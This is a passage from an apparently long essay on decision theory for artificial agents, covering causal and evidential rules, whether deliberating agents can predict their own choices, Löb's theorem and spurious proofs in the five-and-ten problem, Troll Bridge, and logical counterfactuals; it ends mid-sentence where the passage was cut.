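McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, keeps the causal rule but lets context determine what to hold fixed when we suppose a different act. People already do this in conversation. "If Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons" sounds right in a discussion of modern warfare, and "he would have used catapults" sounds right in a discussion of Caesar's own equipment. McNamara represents the context by a question whose answer is held fixed. Acts must not causally affect the answer, and every option must be compatible with each possible answer. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether L is true, so L stays fixed and the agent endorses it. In Newcomb's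 problem, the question is how much money the opaque box holds, so the agent takes both boxes.

Suzie's case raises two such questions. If she holds the answer to "is P true?" fixed, Bet 1 is better in both columns. If she asks whether the laws hold, then in the column where they do, she loses a dollar with Bet 1 and gains a dollar with Bet 2, so Bet 2 is better. McNamara thinks Bet 2 is clearly right and develops the theory further to handle such conflicts. Even so, a designer would have to specify which questions a decision raises, just as they would have to specify the context in Dorr's account.

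In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco questions the assumption in Elga's proof that the agent uses the same probabilities in both choices. Fusco treats the laws as a very accurate predictor of the agent. Once the agent learns the prizes, it may begin to lean towards one act. This leaning is evidence about what it will do, and therefore about what the predictor foresaw, so the agent's probabilities for the past change before it acts.

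Fusco gives the example of someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left 10 dollars in Hoboken if it foresaw that the person would stay, or 15 dollars in Secaucus if it foresaw the trip. Someone who starts out 75 per cent sure of staying values staying at 7.50 dollars and going at 3.75. Because staying has the higher value, it becomes more likely, which raises its value again, until the person is certain to stay. In a Newcomb problem with the same two acts, the same person would end up certain to go. The two decisions start from the same beliefs but end with different ones, so Elga's proof doesn't rule out making both. If the agent faces both of Elga's choices at once, the payoffs add up, and "two boxes" is no longer better in every case unless T is worth more than winning the bet on L.

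Fusco's reply answers the dilemma, but Suzie still loses a dollar. Under the causal rule, Bet 1 scores 9 dollars more than Bet 2 at every value of p, so it ranks higher whatever she expects to do. The New Jersey example also shows that an agent can settle on the smaller prize because of its initial beliefs. Fusco prefers a version of the theory that permits the trip to Secaucus without requiring it.

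Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false. He compares it to a gambler who hears from an oracle that Federer will win 95 per cent of his future matches against Nadal but lose all of those on clay. It would be foolish to bet on Federer in a clay match because of his overall record. Ahmed thinks causal decision theory makes the same mistake, because it judges an act by how it does across many nearby worlds when the agent already knows how it does in the actual one. Evidential decision theory avoids the mistake and recommends Bet 2.

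### Bets on a machine's own memory

Suzie can be trapped only if she accepts a thesis about the whole universe, but a robot only has to believe that its chip works as designed, so that its memory at start-up and its later inputs determine what its arm does. An engineer could offer it Suzie's payoffs with a new P, "the memory at start-up and the inputs since then lead the program to choose Bet 2". Anyone with a copy of the memory and the inputs could check P by running the program. Suppose the robot hasn't worked out which bet the program will choose. Its current choice can't affect its memory at start-up, so the causal rule gives the same scores as before, 11p − 1 for Bet 1 and 11p − 10 for Bet 2. The robot takes Bet 1 and loses a dollar each round, or 1,000 dollars over 1,000 rounds.

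A robot's reward for an ordinary task doesn't depend on whether an earlier state of the machine guaranteed its choice, so it could work for years without being offered such a bet. But anyone with access to its memory and a reason to offer the bet could do so, without strange physics or a supernatural predictor.

The replies also work differently for hardware, because a chip can fail without any law of nature failing. If a stray particle flips a bit, the robot may take Bet 1 even though its memory was leading it to Bet 2, and it then wins 10 dollars. The robot can't be certain that this won't happen, so if Sandgren and Williamson's rule requires certainty, the rule discards nothing and the robot takes Bet 1. A threshold would solve this, but the designer would have to choose one.

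Under Kment's rule, the robot's choice depends on what it believes about the particles. If it thinks their paths are determined too, its act is predetermined and it takes Bet 2. If it is certain that one fault in a billion is truly random, its act is not predetermined, so it follows the causal rule and takes Bet 1. A designer would hardly want such a small difference to decide which bet the robot takes. Under the evidential rule, the robot takes Bet 2 either way, because P is extremely unlikely given that it takes Bet 1. But a robot that followed the evidential rule in every decision would also give something up just to get good news about its battery.

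## Choosing without predicting one's own choice

The five-and-ten robot has trouble comparing its options because it is sure it will take the ten. A simple remedy would be for it to have no opinion about which bill it will take until it has chosen. Some philosophers think every rational agent is already in this position. Isaac Levi gave their thesis its usual name, "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, agents have no probabilities for their own options while they are deciding, or at least should not use them. The thesis covers only the choice an agent is making now. I can assign a probability to what I will order next week, and a waiter can assign one to what I am about to order.

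*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) traces the idea to Frank Ramsey. In 1929 he wrote that when we ask what will probably result from doing p, the answer is a degree of belief in q given p. We can have this without any definite degree of belief in p, because p is not "an intellectual problem" for us to solve but something we make true or false. A designer could follow Ramsey by storing the probability of each outcome given each act directly, instead of calculating it by dividing by the probability of the act. The robot would then never have to compute 0/0, though someone would still have to supply the stored probabilities.

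Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that the probabilities of one's own acts have no role in choosing. Decision makers rank acts by what they expect to result and how much they would like it, then choose the best act, however likely they were to choose it. Huw Price added that, from the agent's own point of view, the agent has no evidence about the choice on which to base a probability.

### Bets on one's own act

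Ramsey measured degrees of belief by the bets people would accept. If you will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, your probability of rain is 0.7. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers what happens when the ticket is on the agent's own act. Suppose the robot can pay P dollars for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it takes the ten. It now has four options:

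- ten with the ticket: 11 − P
- ten without the ticket: 10
- five with the ticket: 5 − P
- five without the ticket: 5

The first is best whenever P is less than 1. The robot will therefore pay anything up to a dollar, even if, before the offer, it was quite unsure what it would do. If this price measured its probability, it would be certain to take the ten. Levi counts an option as available only if the agent has not ruled out taking it, so the ten would be the only option left, and rules of rational choice would never exclude anything. To avoid this, he denies that agents should have probabilities for their options that they could use to calculate expected values. He thinks other probabilities for one's options would be useless in deliberation, but not incoherent.

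Tickets on the five give odder results. If a ticket costs P dollars and pays S dollars when the robot takes the five, buying it and taking the five is worth 5 + S − P, which is more than 10 whenever P is less than S − 5.

| Prize for taking the five | Highest price the robot would pay | Price as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | 50% |
| $20 | $15 | 75% |
| $100 | $95 | 95% |

The three percentages can't all be the robot's probability of taking the five-dollar bill. The price reflects the five-dollar difference in value between the bills. As Liu and Price explain, a bet on one's present act adds a prize to one of the options, so the agent's response reveals its preferences rather than its expectations.

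Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that this is a problem with bets. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it. The bet changes the probability, but that doesn't mean there was none before. He also rejects Levi's sense of "available", because someone who is certain they won't drink petrol with dinner is still able to drink it. This seems right, and the robot needs the same distinction to keep "take the five" on its list.

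### What an agent would lose without these probabilities

Hájek points out that an agent with no probability for an act must also lack probabilities for some other propositions. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. Similarly, if the robot believes that the second machine reads "five" exactly when it takes the five, it can't have a probability for the reading. Ramsey's approach still allows it a probability for the reading *given* each act. But the causal rule requires probabilities for the facts that an act doesn't affect, and the reading may be one of them.

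Hájek argues against Price that agents usually have more evidence about their own choices than onlookers do, because they can notice a slight inclination towards, say, red wine before anyone else can. He also thinks it would be strange if a person's probabilities vanished when deliberation began and reappeared when it ended. Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that such gaps are ordinary. For example, a detective who was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it might now be thinking about new evidence. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75 per cent sure, and she has not yet arrived at another figure.

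In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Liu and Price argue that Hájek refutes some weak arguments but overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis. They offer a version based on how people know their own minds. Suppose a guest at a bed and breakfast hears two questions: "Will you have toast?" and "Do you expect to order toast today?" Normally the guest can answer the second only by deciding the first. A phone could forecast the order from previous breakfasts, but it is not responsible for ordering.

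In 2002, James Joyce argued against Levi that agents need beliefs about their own decisions. On his account, becoming sure that one has decided on an act is part of deciding on it. Such a belief is self-fulfilling, so an agent can adopt it without first having evidence for it. Yet Joyce also thinks that deliberating agents may ignore any evidence about what they are likely to do. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about whether to call an intention a belief. Their reading of the dispute is persuasive, but Fernandes (2016) argues in *A Deliberative Account of Causation* that accounts like Joyce's depend on an unexplained ability to believe things at will. She requires instead that an agent's beliefs leave open how it will decide, while its decision settles what it will do. The five-and-ten robot's decision does settle what it will do, but its beliefs don't leave that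 decision open, because it has already deduced its choice.

Sometimes an agent's own leanings are evidence about what its act would cause. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) discusses a case by Andy Egan in which you can shoot a bad king. Success is worth 10, a miss is worth −10 because the king will have you tortured, and not shooting is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people like you have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Seventy per cent of those with the lesion shoot, compared with 10 per cent of those without it.

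- Before you lean either way, shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4.
- If you learn that you will shoot, the probability of the lesion rises to 0.21/0.28 = 0.75, and shooting is worth −5.
- If you learn that you won't, it falls to 0.09/0.72 = 0.125, and shooting is worth 7.5.

Whichever option you lean towards, the other starts to look better. Joyce adopts a model by Brian Skyrms in which agents repeatedly adjust the probabilities of their acts until no further adjustment is needed. Here you stop adjusting when the probability of the lesion is 0.5. Both options are then worth 0, and you may take either. Your probability of shooting is then 0.4 if you hold fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, and 0.6 if you hold fixed what shooting indicates about the lesion. Joyce prefers the first method but has no principled argument against the second.

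A complete ban on an agent using its own leanings is too strong, because a robot that never consulted them would go on valuing the shot at 4. The fact that an agent probably won't take an option is no reason to drop it from the comparison, and this narrower rule survives Hájek's and Joyce's objections. Some agents may care whether they do what others predict, so Joyce goes too far in saying that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy.

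### A machine that does the opposite

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) imagines a machine that predicts people's acts with 99 per cent accuracy, and a rebel called Bob. If Bob sees a prediction that he will do something with a probability of 50 per cent or more, he doesn't do it. If the figure is lower, he does. The machine predicts Bob well as long as he doesn't see the result, but it can't show him a correct prediction. Three assumptions conflict:

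1. A process f correctly predicts the outcome of every process.
2. A process g, when given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
3. Someone runs g with f's prediction as its input.

The halting problem has the same structure. No program can work out, for every program and input, whether the given program will eventually stop, because one could build a program that consults the answer about itself and does the opposite.

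Bob's behaviour need not involve any chance. A contrary version of the robot could read a screen and take the five if the screen shows "ten", and the ten if it shows "five". An engineer who knows what the screen will show can predict the robot's act and seal the prediction in an envelope. Only a prediction that the robot reads before acting has to be wrong. Adding chance can make a correct prediction on the screen possible. If the robot takes the ten with probability 1 − p whenever the screen gives that probability as p, the screen can correctly show 0.5.

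The ordinary five-and-ten robot takes the ten if the screen shows "ten". It isn't contrary, so this argument doesn't rule out that it knows what it will do. But a designer who wants a decision procedure for all agents can't have it begin by giving each one a correct prediction of its own choice.

### "I effectively run on this computer"

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor starts her account of physics and choice from an agent's power to defy predictions. She takes it as basic that an agent observes, thinks and acts, and she explains what a hypothesis means by how an agent could refute it. She then defines causes and physical laws in terms of what agents can do, whereas decision theorists usually start from physics and try to fit agents into it.

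| Hypothesis | How the agent could refute it |
|---|---|
| I will take the ten | Take the five |
| I will do f(), where f is a program I can run | Compute f() and do something else |
| If I take the five, I will see O | Take the five and see something else |
| This computer follows program M | Find a step in its log that M doesn't allow |
| I effectively run on this computer | Find a time when what I see or do differs from its input or output |

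The agent can refute the first two whatever the rest of the world is like, so Taylor says neither can hold as a law. It can refute the third only if taking the five would lead to something other than O. An agent can therefore have testable beliefs about the consequences of all its options at once, without any belief about which one it will take. Taylor treats causes outside the agent in the same way. "If the match is struck, it will light" is a hypothesis that an agent able to strike the match could refute.

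The last hypothesis seems vulnerable to the same trick as the second, because an agent that runs on a computer could simulate that computer, find out what it will do at time t, and do something else. Taylor replies that the simulation would finish too late. The agent is running on the computer it is simulating, so by the time it has simulated t steps, time t has passed and it has already acted.

A much faster computer outside can't get round this by running a copy and sending the agent the result before t, because the result becomes one of the agent's inputs and the copy needs the same input. The outside computer would have to determine what to send before it had worked out what the agent would do on receiving it. The same difficulty arose with the prediction machine and Bob. Taylor concludes that free choice and determinism are compatible because of limits on what the agent can know. She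 accommodates exact copies by holding that an agent can effectively run on several computers at once.

She also considers whether the agent and its computer would both cause the same act, as in Kim's exclusion argument. For Taylor, a cause is something an agent could change to get a different effect, so she asks how the agent could change the computer's output at time t separately from its own decision at t. It could install a circuit at an earlier time u to overwrite the output. The earlier decision would then fix the output, and the decision at t would have no influence on it. If the agent installs no circuit, its decision at t fixes the output, so the two interventions are never both effective and don't compete.

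This answer won't satisfy Kim, who wanted to know which of two states produces the movement when nobody overwrites anything. It helps a designer more, because it gives the robot one consistent set of interventions to reason about. Taylor acknowledges that she hasn't proved the whole account free of paradox.

Her account has two further problems as a guide for the robot. First, a robot can deduce what its program will do without simulating it. The five-and-ten robot reaches "I will take the ten" by a short deduction, well before its arm moves, so the delay doesn't protect it. It could, in Taylor's sense, refute the prediction by taking the five, but its program guarantees that it won't. A designer could add a rule that blocks such proofs, but that rule belongs to the logical side of the problem. Second, a robot that takes the ten never tests "if I take the five, I will see O". Calling this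 claim refutable means that the robot *would* see something else if the claim were false and it took the five, which is another action counterfactual.

### Motor commands that have no causes

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz builds an agent that treats its options as if they came from outside the world, though he doesn't believe that any real agent's choices do. He starts from how people ordinarily assess a choice. Jack can take the bus into town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody thinks this is a reason to hire it. We consider the consequences of hiring it and ignore what would have caused him to do so.

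Schwarz then asks how to build a robot whose processor sends signals down wires to its limbs. Schwarz has the robot choose among *motor commands*, X₁, X₂ and so on, rather than options such as "raise the left arm", because the same signal can have different effects. X₂ usually raises the left arm, but if the robot is standing against a wall, the same command makes the arm push against the wall, which may be a good idea or a terrible one. The robot's database contains what is likely to follow each command in various circumstances.

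A motor command such as X₂ is a basic symbol in the robot's reasoning. It doesn't mean "I raise my arm" or "current flows in this wire", and no belief about arms or wires logically rules it out. Schwarz gives the commands three other features.

- *They have effects but no causes.* The database contains nothing about what would have made the robot choose X₂. The robot therefore can't prefer X₂ because of some past that would have led to it. It doesn't regard its choice as random either, since it has no information about where the choice comes from.
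- *They are always available.* A robot that is switched off isn't choosing, so it needn't plan for that case. If it worried that a demon might stop it from choosing X₂, it could consider *trying* to choose X₂, but then it could worry that the demon would stop it from trying.
- *The robot learns their effects by trial and error.* Early in its life it issues commands at random and watches what happens. It can later generalise, as people do when they have lifted both lighter and heavier weights and infer that they can lift 18 kilograms.

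Schwarz calls these free-floating choices fictions. When a robot "chooses X₂", its decision module really sends a signal down a wire and updates the database so that X₂ becomes certain. An accurate model would represent the robot as a physical system, but it would be far harder to use, and Schwarz doubts that an agent could deliberate with it. He suspects that people work in roughly the same way, and that the best we can do may be to "play along with the fiction."

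### Where the fiction costs money

Suppose the five-and-ten robot has two commands, FIVE and TEN. After some random trials, its database shows that FIVE usually brings five dollars and TEN usually brings ten. The robot can look up both results without assigning a probability to either command, so it never divides by zero. It also learns about FIVE from trials in which it worked normally, whereas the agent in MIRI's example associated the untaken path with damage from a cosmic ray. If a screen displays a message that the robot is about to take the ten, FIVE stays on the robot's list of available commands.

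To get these benefits, the robot has to set aside its deduction that the arm will go to the ten. Otherwise it could combine that deduction with "FIVE sends the arm to the five" and conclude that FIVE won't happen or won't work. Schwarz's design thus applies the useful part of the deliberation thesis, because the robot may predict its act but doesn't use that prediction when comparing commands.

The design also handles the weak battery correctly, because random trials break the link between having a weak battery and taking the five, as a coin toss does in a drug trial. The robot therefore doesn't conclude that TEN keeps its battery healthy.

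Suppose again that the second machine pays an extra ten dollars whenever it reads "five". The robot's earnings depend on when the machine takes its reading.

| What the second machine reads | Value of FIVE in the database | Value of TEN in the database | The robot earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register that the command writes to | $15 | $10 | $15 |
| The comparison that leads to the command | $5 | $10 | $10 |

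In the first case the reading is an effect of the command. The robot discovers during its trials that FIVE brings the bonus, and it takes the five. In the second case the machine reads the process that will select the command. A random source selected the commands during the trials, so the robot found no link between FIVE and the bonus. Its comparison still favours the ten, and it earns ten dollars a round. A robot whose comparison favoured the five would earn 15. Schwarz's robot therefore earns five dollars less than it could in every round, and it never sees a result that contradicts its database.

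A causal decision theorist would defend the robot, as in Newcomb's problem, because the second machine finishes reading before the robot issues its command. But the designer writes the program before the machine reads anything, and can see that another program would earn more. The obvious fix is to include the causes of commands in the database. The robot could then connect FIVE with an earlier reading of "five", but it could also connect TEN with a healthy battery, and would again be choosing acts for the good news they bring. The design passes the test about credit by leaving out the information it needs to pass the test about what else changes. Schwarz accepts that his picture leads to puzzles, and gives a version of Ahmed's bet on the laws as one example.

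### Judging from outside and choosing from inside

This is the first point where the robot's problem differs from the problem of mental causation. Philosophers of mental causation judge an agent from outside. They ask what an act, such as a finger moving to a light switch, depended on, and they can use any fact about the agent, including its exact brain state and which act it performed. But a designer has to give the robot a rule that the robot itself can use before it has chosen.

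More information generally helps an observer. An engineer who knows that the register held "ten" can better explain why the arm went to the ten. But the same fact can ruin the robot's comparison, either by removing the five from its options or by making it treat taking the five as a malfunction. The robot's rule therefore has to specify which true information to set aside. Explaining a past act doesn't require this, so even a complete answer to Kim wouldn't tell a designer what the rule should exclude.

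The difference also appears in accounts of what makes something an agent. Gary Drescher calls a deterministic system a "choice machine" if we can sensibly ask whether it acted for a goal and whether another action would have achieved that goal better. Taylor contrasts this outside view with her own, which starts with an agent that doesn't yet know what it will do. A designer needs the outside view to assess the program and the agent's view to write the rule it follows. The best act can differ between the two views, as it does when the second machine reads the comparison.

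## Choices that are settled by logic

A robot that knows its own source code can work out what it will do before it does it. It could imagine choosing differently because of a fault in its chip or a slightly different early universe, but neither would change what its program outputs for a given input, which is a mathematical fact, like the product of two numbers. A *logical counterfactual* is a statement of what would be true if such a fact were different. Nobody has a satisfactory account of these statements, and an agent that chooses by proving theorems can make a plainly wrong choice if it uses ordinary logic in their place.

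### How a proof-based agent comes to take the five

A *proof-based agent* searches for proofs about the results of its acts and chooses according to what it finds. Suppose a designer replaces the robot's comparison with such a search, as Demski and Garrabrant do in their version of the problem. Write A for the agent's output and U for the dollars it gets:

```
A:  search, up to a time limit, for a proof of a sentence of the form
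      "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"
      where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds one with x > y, output 5
    otherwise, output 10

U:  if A = 10, output 10
    if A = 5, output 5
```

If the time limit is long enough, the agent takes the five. This is surprising because the five never pays more than the ten, so one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten.

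The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can express sentences about what PA itself proves. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, gives the theorem in this form, for any sentence P:

- If PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P.

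People who trust Peano arithmetic (PA) believe "if PA proves P, then P" for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this conditional only when it also proves P.

Now let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof with x > y, since 5 is more than 0, and the agent outputs 5.
3. Since A = 5, the second program gives U = 5. The first half of P is true.
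4. Since A = 5, "A = 10" is false. A plain logical conditional with a false "if" part is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 only trace what two short programs do, and PA can trace them too. PA therefore proves "if P is provable, then P".
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

A real search has a limit, so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Andrew Critch supplied one, but Levine lists an open problem about how long the shortest proof of the conclusion can be, given the length of the proof in step 6. An answer would help determine how long this agent has to search before it goes wrong.

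### Why the agent's proof tells it nothing about the ten

PA's proof is correct. The conditional in step 4, which logicians call a *material conditional*, means only "either A is not 10, or U is 0". One could prove this by showing that the ten pays nothing, or by showing that the agent won't take the ten. The second kind of proof contains no information about what the ten pays, but the agent's search treats both kinds alike. PA also proves "if A = 10 then U = 10", directly from the second program. The two conditionals are consistent, and together they imply that A is not 10, which is true. Once an agent provably won't take an act, it can prove, for any amount, that if it takes the act, it gets that amount.

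Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*. More thinking doesn't correct it, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the ten and so never sees the result. They admit that their example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. An agent that tried short proofs first, and acted on whatever comparison it found, would take the ten, because the true payoffs are easy to prove. But if someone replaced the second program with an equivalent one that was harder to analyse, the proof of the true payoffs would get longer, while the spurious proof would stay about the same length. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't prevent the problem either, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this choice can reason the same way on the assumption that it does.

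Löb's theorem can also help agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have now checked this kind of cooperation by computer, in the proof language Lean. Two FairBots need to know only what they will both do, but the five-and-ten agent needs to know what would follow from something it won't do, which material conditionals can't express.

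### Doing whatever one proves one won't do

The best-known fix adds a rule that the agent must first look for a proof that it won't take some act, and if it finds one, take that act at once. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe". If PA is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof, because it would then take the act and make the proof's conclusion false. The agent therefore can't prove that an act leads to a given payoff merely by proving that it won't take the act.

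The rule breaks the derivation at step 2, where PA would now have to prove that the agent gets past the first check. That means proving that PA contains no proof of "A is not 10". An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that there is a sentence PA doesn't prove would show that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is a special case of Löb's theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

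This protection depends on sound reasoning. If an agent used a false premise about its program to "prove" that it would never drive off a cliff, the rule would make it drive off. The protection also fails if the search for proofs stops too early. Suppose the robot always stores a picture of the bill it is about to take. It might prove that the picture shows a ten before it has proved anything about its act. If it then supposes that it takes the five, the picture must also show a five, and any payoff follows from the contradiction. With more time, the robot would combine these facts into a proof that it won't take the five, and the rule would apply.

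Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an agent that avoids spurious proofs by searching through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks every act and takes the first one for which PA proves "if I take this act, I get this outcome". In the five-and-ten problem it starts with ten dollars. A proof that the five brings ten dollars would amount to a proof that the agent won't take the five. But the agent would take the five if it found that proof, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, then, there is no such proof. The agent does find a proof that the ten brings ten dollars, so it takes the ten. With this search order, an act that the agent had proved it won't take would look excellent instead of worthless, so the agent would take it, much as the chicken rule requires.

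The method has three limits. It needs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether a proof exists, though Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not write a practical program. It also needs outcomes to be provable, and they aren't when chance is involved. The most revealing limit is that it can misjudge the options of a program other than itself. Suppose the acts High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program always outputs Low. PA proves that this program doesn't output Med, so it also proves "if it outputs Med, the outcome is 3". If the search tries Med before High, it selects Med as the best act. The original five-and-ten robot, which just compares two numbers, is a program of this kind. An engineer therefore can't use the method to work out what that robot would have got by taking the five.

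### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge decision problem, an agent can escape the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem and still reason badly about an act it won't take. Sam Eisenstat found the results, and Abram Demski wrote them up. The agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay put, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent looks for proofs of what each act is worth, takes the act with the highest proven value, and stays put if there is a tie. Let P be the statement "if I cross, I get −10".

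1. Suppose P is provable, and suppose that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is worth more than staying. So it has proved both that crossing gives −10 and that crossing gives some other amount.
3. PA can verify that the agent crosses, so PA proves that two different numbers are equal. PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
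5. So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds that crossing gives −10 and stays put.

Staying off the bridge is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. It is much stranger for the agent to be certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent.

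In a version with probabilities, the agent makes a worse choice. It gives probability zero to anything it can refute, and it follows the chicken rule by crossing if its probability of crossing is zero. The troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent can prove that crossing ends badly, it would cross only because of the rule, so crossing would end badly. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing ends badly, so it doesn't cross, even if the explosion would lose it only a millionth of a point and however unlikely it thinks an inconsistency is.

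Crossing doesn't make PA inconsistent, any more than taking the five drains the robot's battery. Some readers still find the agent's reasoning sensible, because crossing really would be a sign that something had gone wrong with its logic. Troll Bridge is a contrived problem that few designers need to worry about, but dropping the chicken rule brings back the spurious proofs, which arise in far simpler problems.

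In the comments on Jessica Taylor's post *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Demski suggests that an agent could avoid both problems by treating the probability of an outcome given an act as basic, as Hájek does, instead of calculating it by division or deriving it from a material conditional. The agent could then be sure that it won't cross the bridge and still expect the bridge to hold if it did. As with Ramsey's similar approach to deliberation, someone would still have to supply the right probabilities.

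### Which other facts change with the output?

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a *counterpossible*. On the standard theories of Stalnaker and Lewis, every counterpossible is true, for the same reason that every material conditional with a false "if" part is true. This view, called *vacuism*, has odd results. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) compares two sentences about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, which is impossible. One is that if he had really done it, we would have been surprised, and the other is that if he had done it, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. Vacuism makes both true, but most people think only the first is true, and non-vacuists try to respect this judgment.

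Huang and Wen add two kinds of worlds where the impossible happens. In the first kind, some deep fact about nature is different but classical logic still holds. This lets them say that if gold had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal, even though gold's atomic number is necessarily 79. In the second kind, logic itself fails, and any sentence can be true or false regardless of which others are true. They also require that there always be at least one world to consult, so that a conditional with an impossible "if" part isn't automatically true.

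This theory gives a designer a consistent way to write down "if the program output five, the second machine would read five", but no way to find out whether it is true, because the modeller chooses the relevant worlds by hand. If the robot's program outputs five in a world where logic fails, nothing follows about any other program. If classical logic still holds there, some axiom of arithmetic or some fact about the program must be false, and the theory doesn't determine which.

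The other attempt that Soares and Fallenstein examine adapts causal models by adding a node for the output of the agent's algorithm, with arrows to every physical event that depends on that output. The agent evaluates an act by setting this node and following the arrows. This is one way to formalize updateless decision theory, in which the agent chooses an output for its algorithm instead of one physical movement. Functional decision theory needs a similar construction.

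Somebody first has to recognise the algorithm in the physical world, even when a programmer has written it in another language or disguised it. A machine that does the same as the robot 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise also needs an arrow in the graph, though it isn't a copy. Even with every node in place, the agent needs to know how a change at one node affects the others. A program that calls the robot's program clearly changes with it, but it is much less clear what happens to a program that contains no reference to the robot and bases its decisions on a rough model of how the robot behaves.

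This is the second point where the analogy with mental causation fails. For the three-register chip, Woodward's exemption left a designer to choose among four consistent answers, each a physically possible combination of register values.

There is no consistent way to determine what else would be different if the program's output were different. Suppose the original program, which compares 5 with 10 and outputs the larger, had output 5. Perhaps 5 would have been larger than 10, in which case every shop till in the world would also give different results. Or perhaps one step of the calculation would have come out differently in this robot alone, but then an exact copy of the program would have a different output for the same input. The output of a program that finds the larger number by subtraction might also change, depending on which of these we suppose. An interventionist can use supervenience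 to determine which physical states can go with a different mental state, but has no comparable rule for which other mathematical facts go with a different output.

A designer can't solve this problem just by listing some impossible combinations and giving each a probability, as one could with the registers. Every combination on the list would contain a contradiction, and a robot using ordinary logic could derive any statement from it. So the designer would also have to restrict what the robot may infer.

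People do seem to reason about what would follow if a logically false claim were true. Soares and Fallenstein mention P = NP, the claim that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. If it were true, the cryptography that protects the internet would fail, and this conditional would still seem right after a proof that P and NP are different. The example is encouraging, but people know in advance which facts about cryptography depend on the claim, whereas a robot can't look up which facts depend on the output of its own program.

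### Prices for unproved mathematics

An agent that hasn't yet worked out its output could treat it as uncertain, like tomorrow's weather. *Logical induction* is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. Levine describes it as a market in which each sentence is a stock whose price changes daily as a slow process proves more theorems. By definition, no trader who can compute its trades efficiently and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. An agent could use the prices to estimate its payoff given each act, then take the act with the higher estimate.

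*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how this agent can keep taking the five. Suppose a trader who starts with most of the market's money bets that the agent will get five dollars if it takes the five, and nothing if it takes the ten. Each bet is void if its condition isn't met. The agent takes the five, so the first bet is accurate and the second is cancelled. The trader loses no money and can do the same in the next round. The agent is again relying on a false belief that it never tests. According to a comment below the post, a market would solve this simple version if its prices were consistent with basic logic and it gave probability 1 to everything already proved. The obstacle matters in problems where the agent can't prove what its actions will lead to.

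The usual remedy is *exploration*, in which the agent occasionally takes each act at random, so that bets on each act sometimes count. The agent then learns to take the ten in all but a small fraction of rounds. According to Demski and Garrabrant, exploration works only if the agent can't foresee when it will explore, because otherwise it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about the rest. Random acts can also be disastrous when an agent makes many important decisions.

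A deeper problem is that an act has different consequences when the agent does it at random. Suppose the second machine pays the robot 100 dollars times the probability it assigned to the robot taking the five. A robot that nearly always takes the five earns about 105 dollars a round, and one that nearly always takes the ten earns about 10. But the second machine can't predict the random choices, so in those rounds the robot finds that taking the ten always pays five dollars more. It learns to take the ten and loses the large payment, as Schwarz's robot did when the second machine read the comparison.

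The second obstacle concerns facts the agent has already worked out. The agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, and a powerful predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward, say 100 dollars, provided the predictor expects that it *would* take the five if the bit were 0. Before anyone knows the bit, the options are worth:

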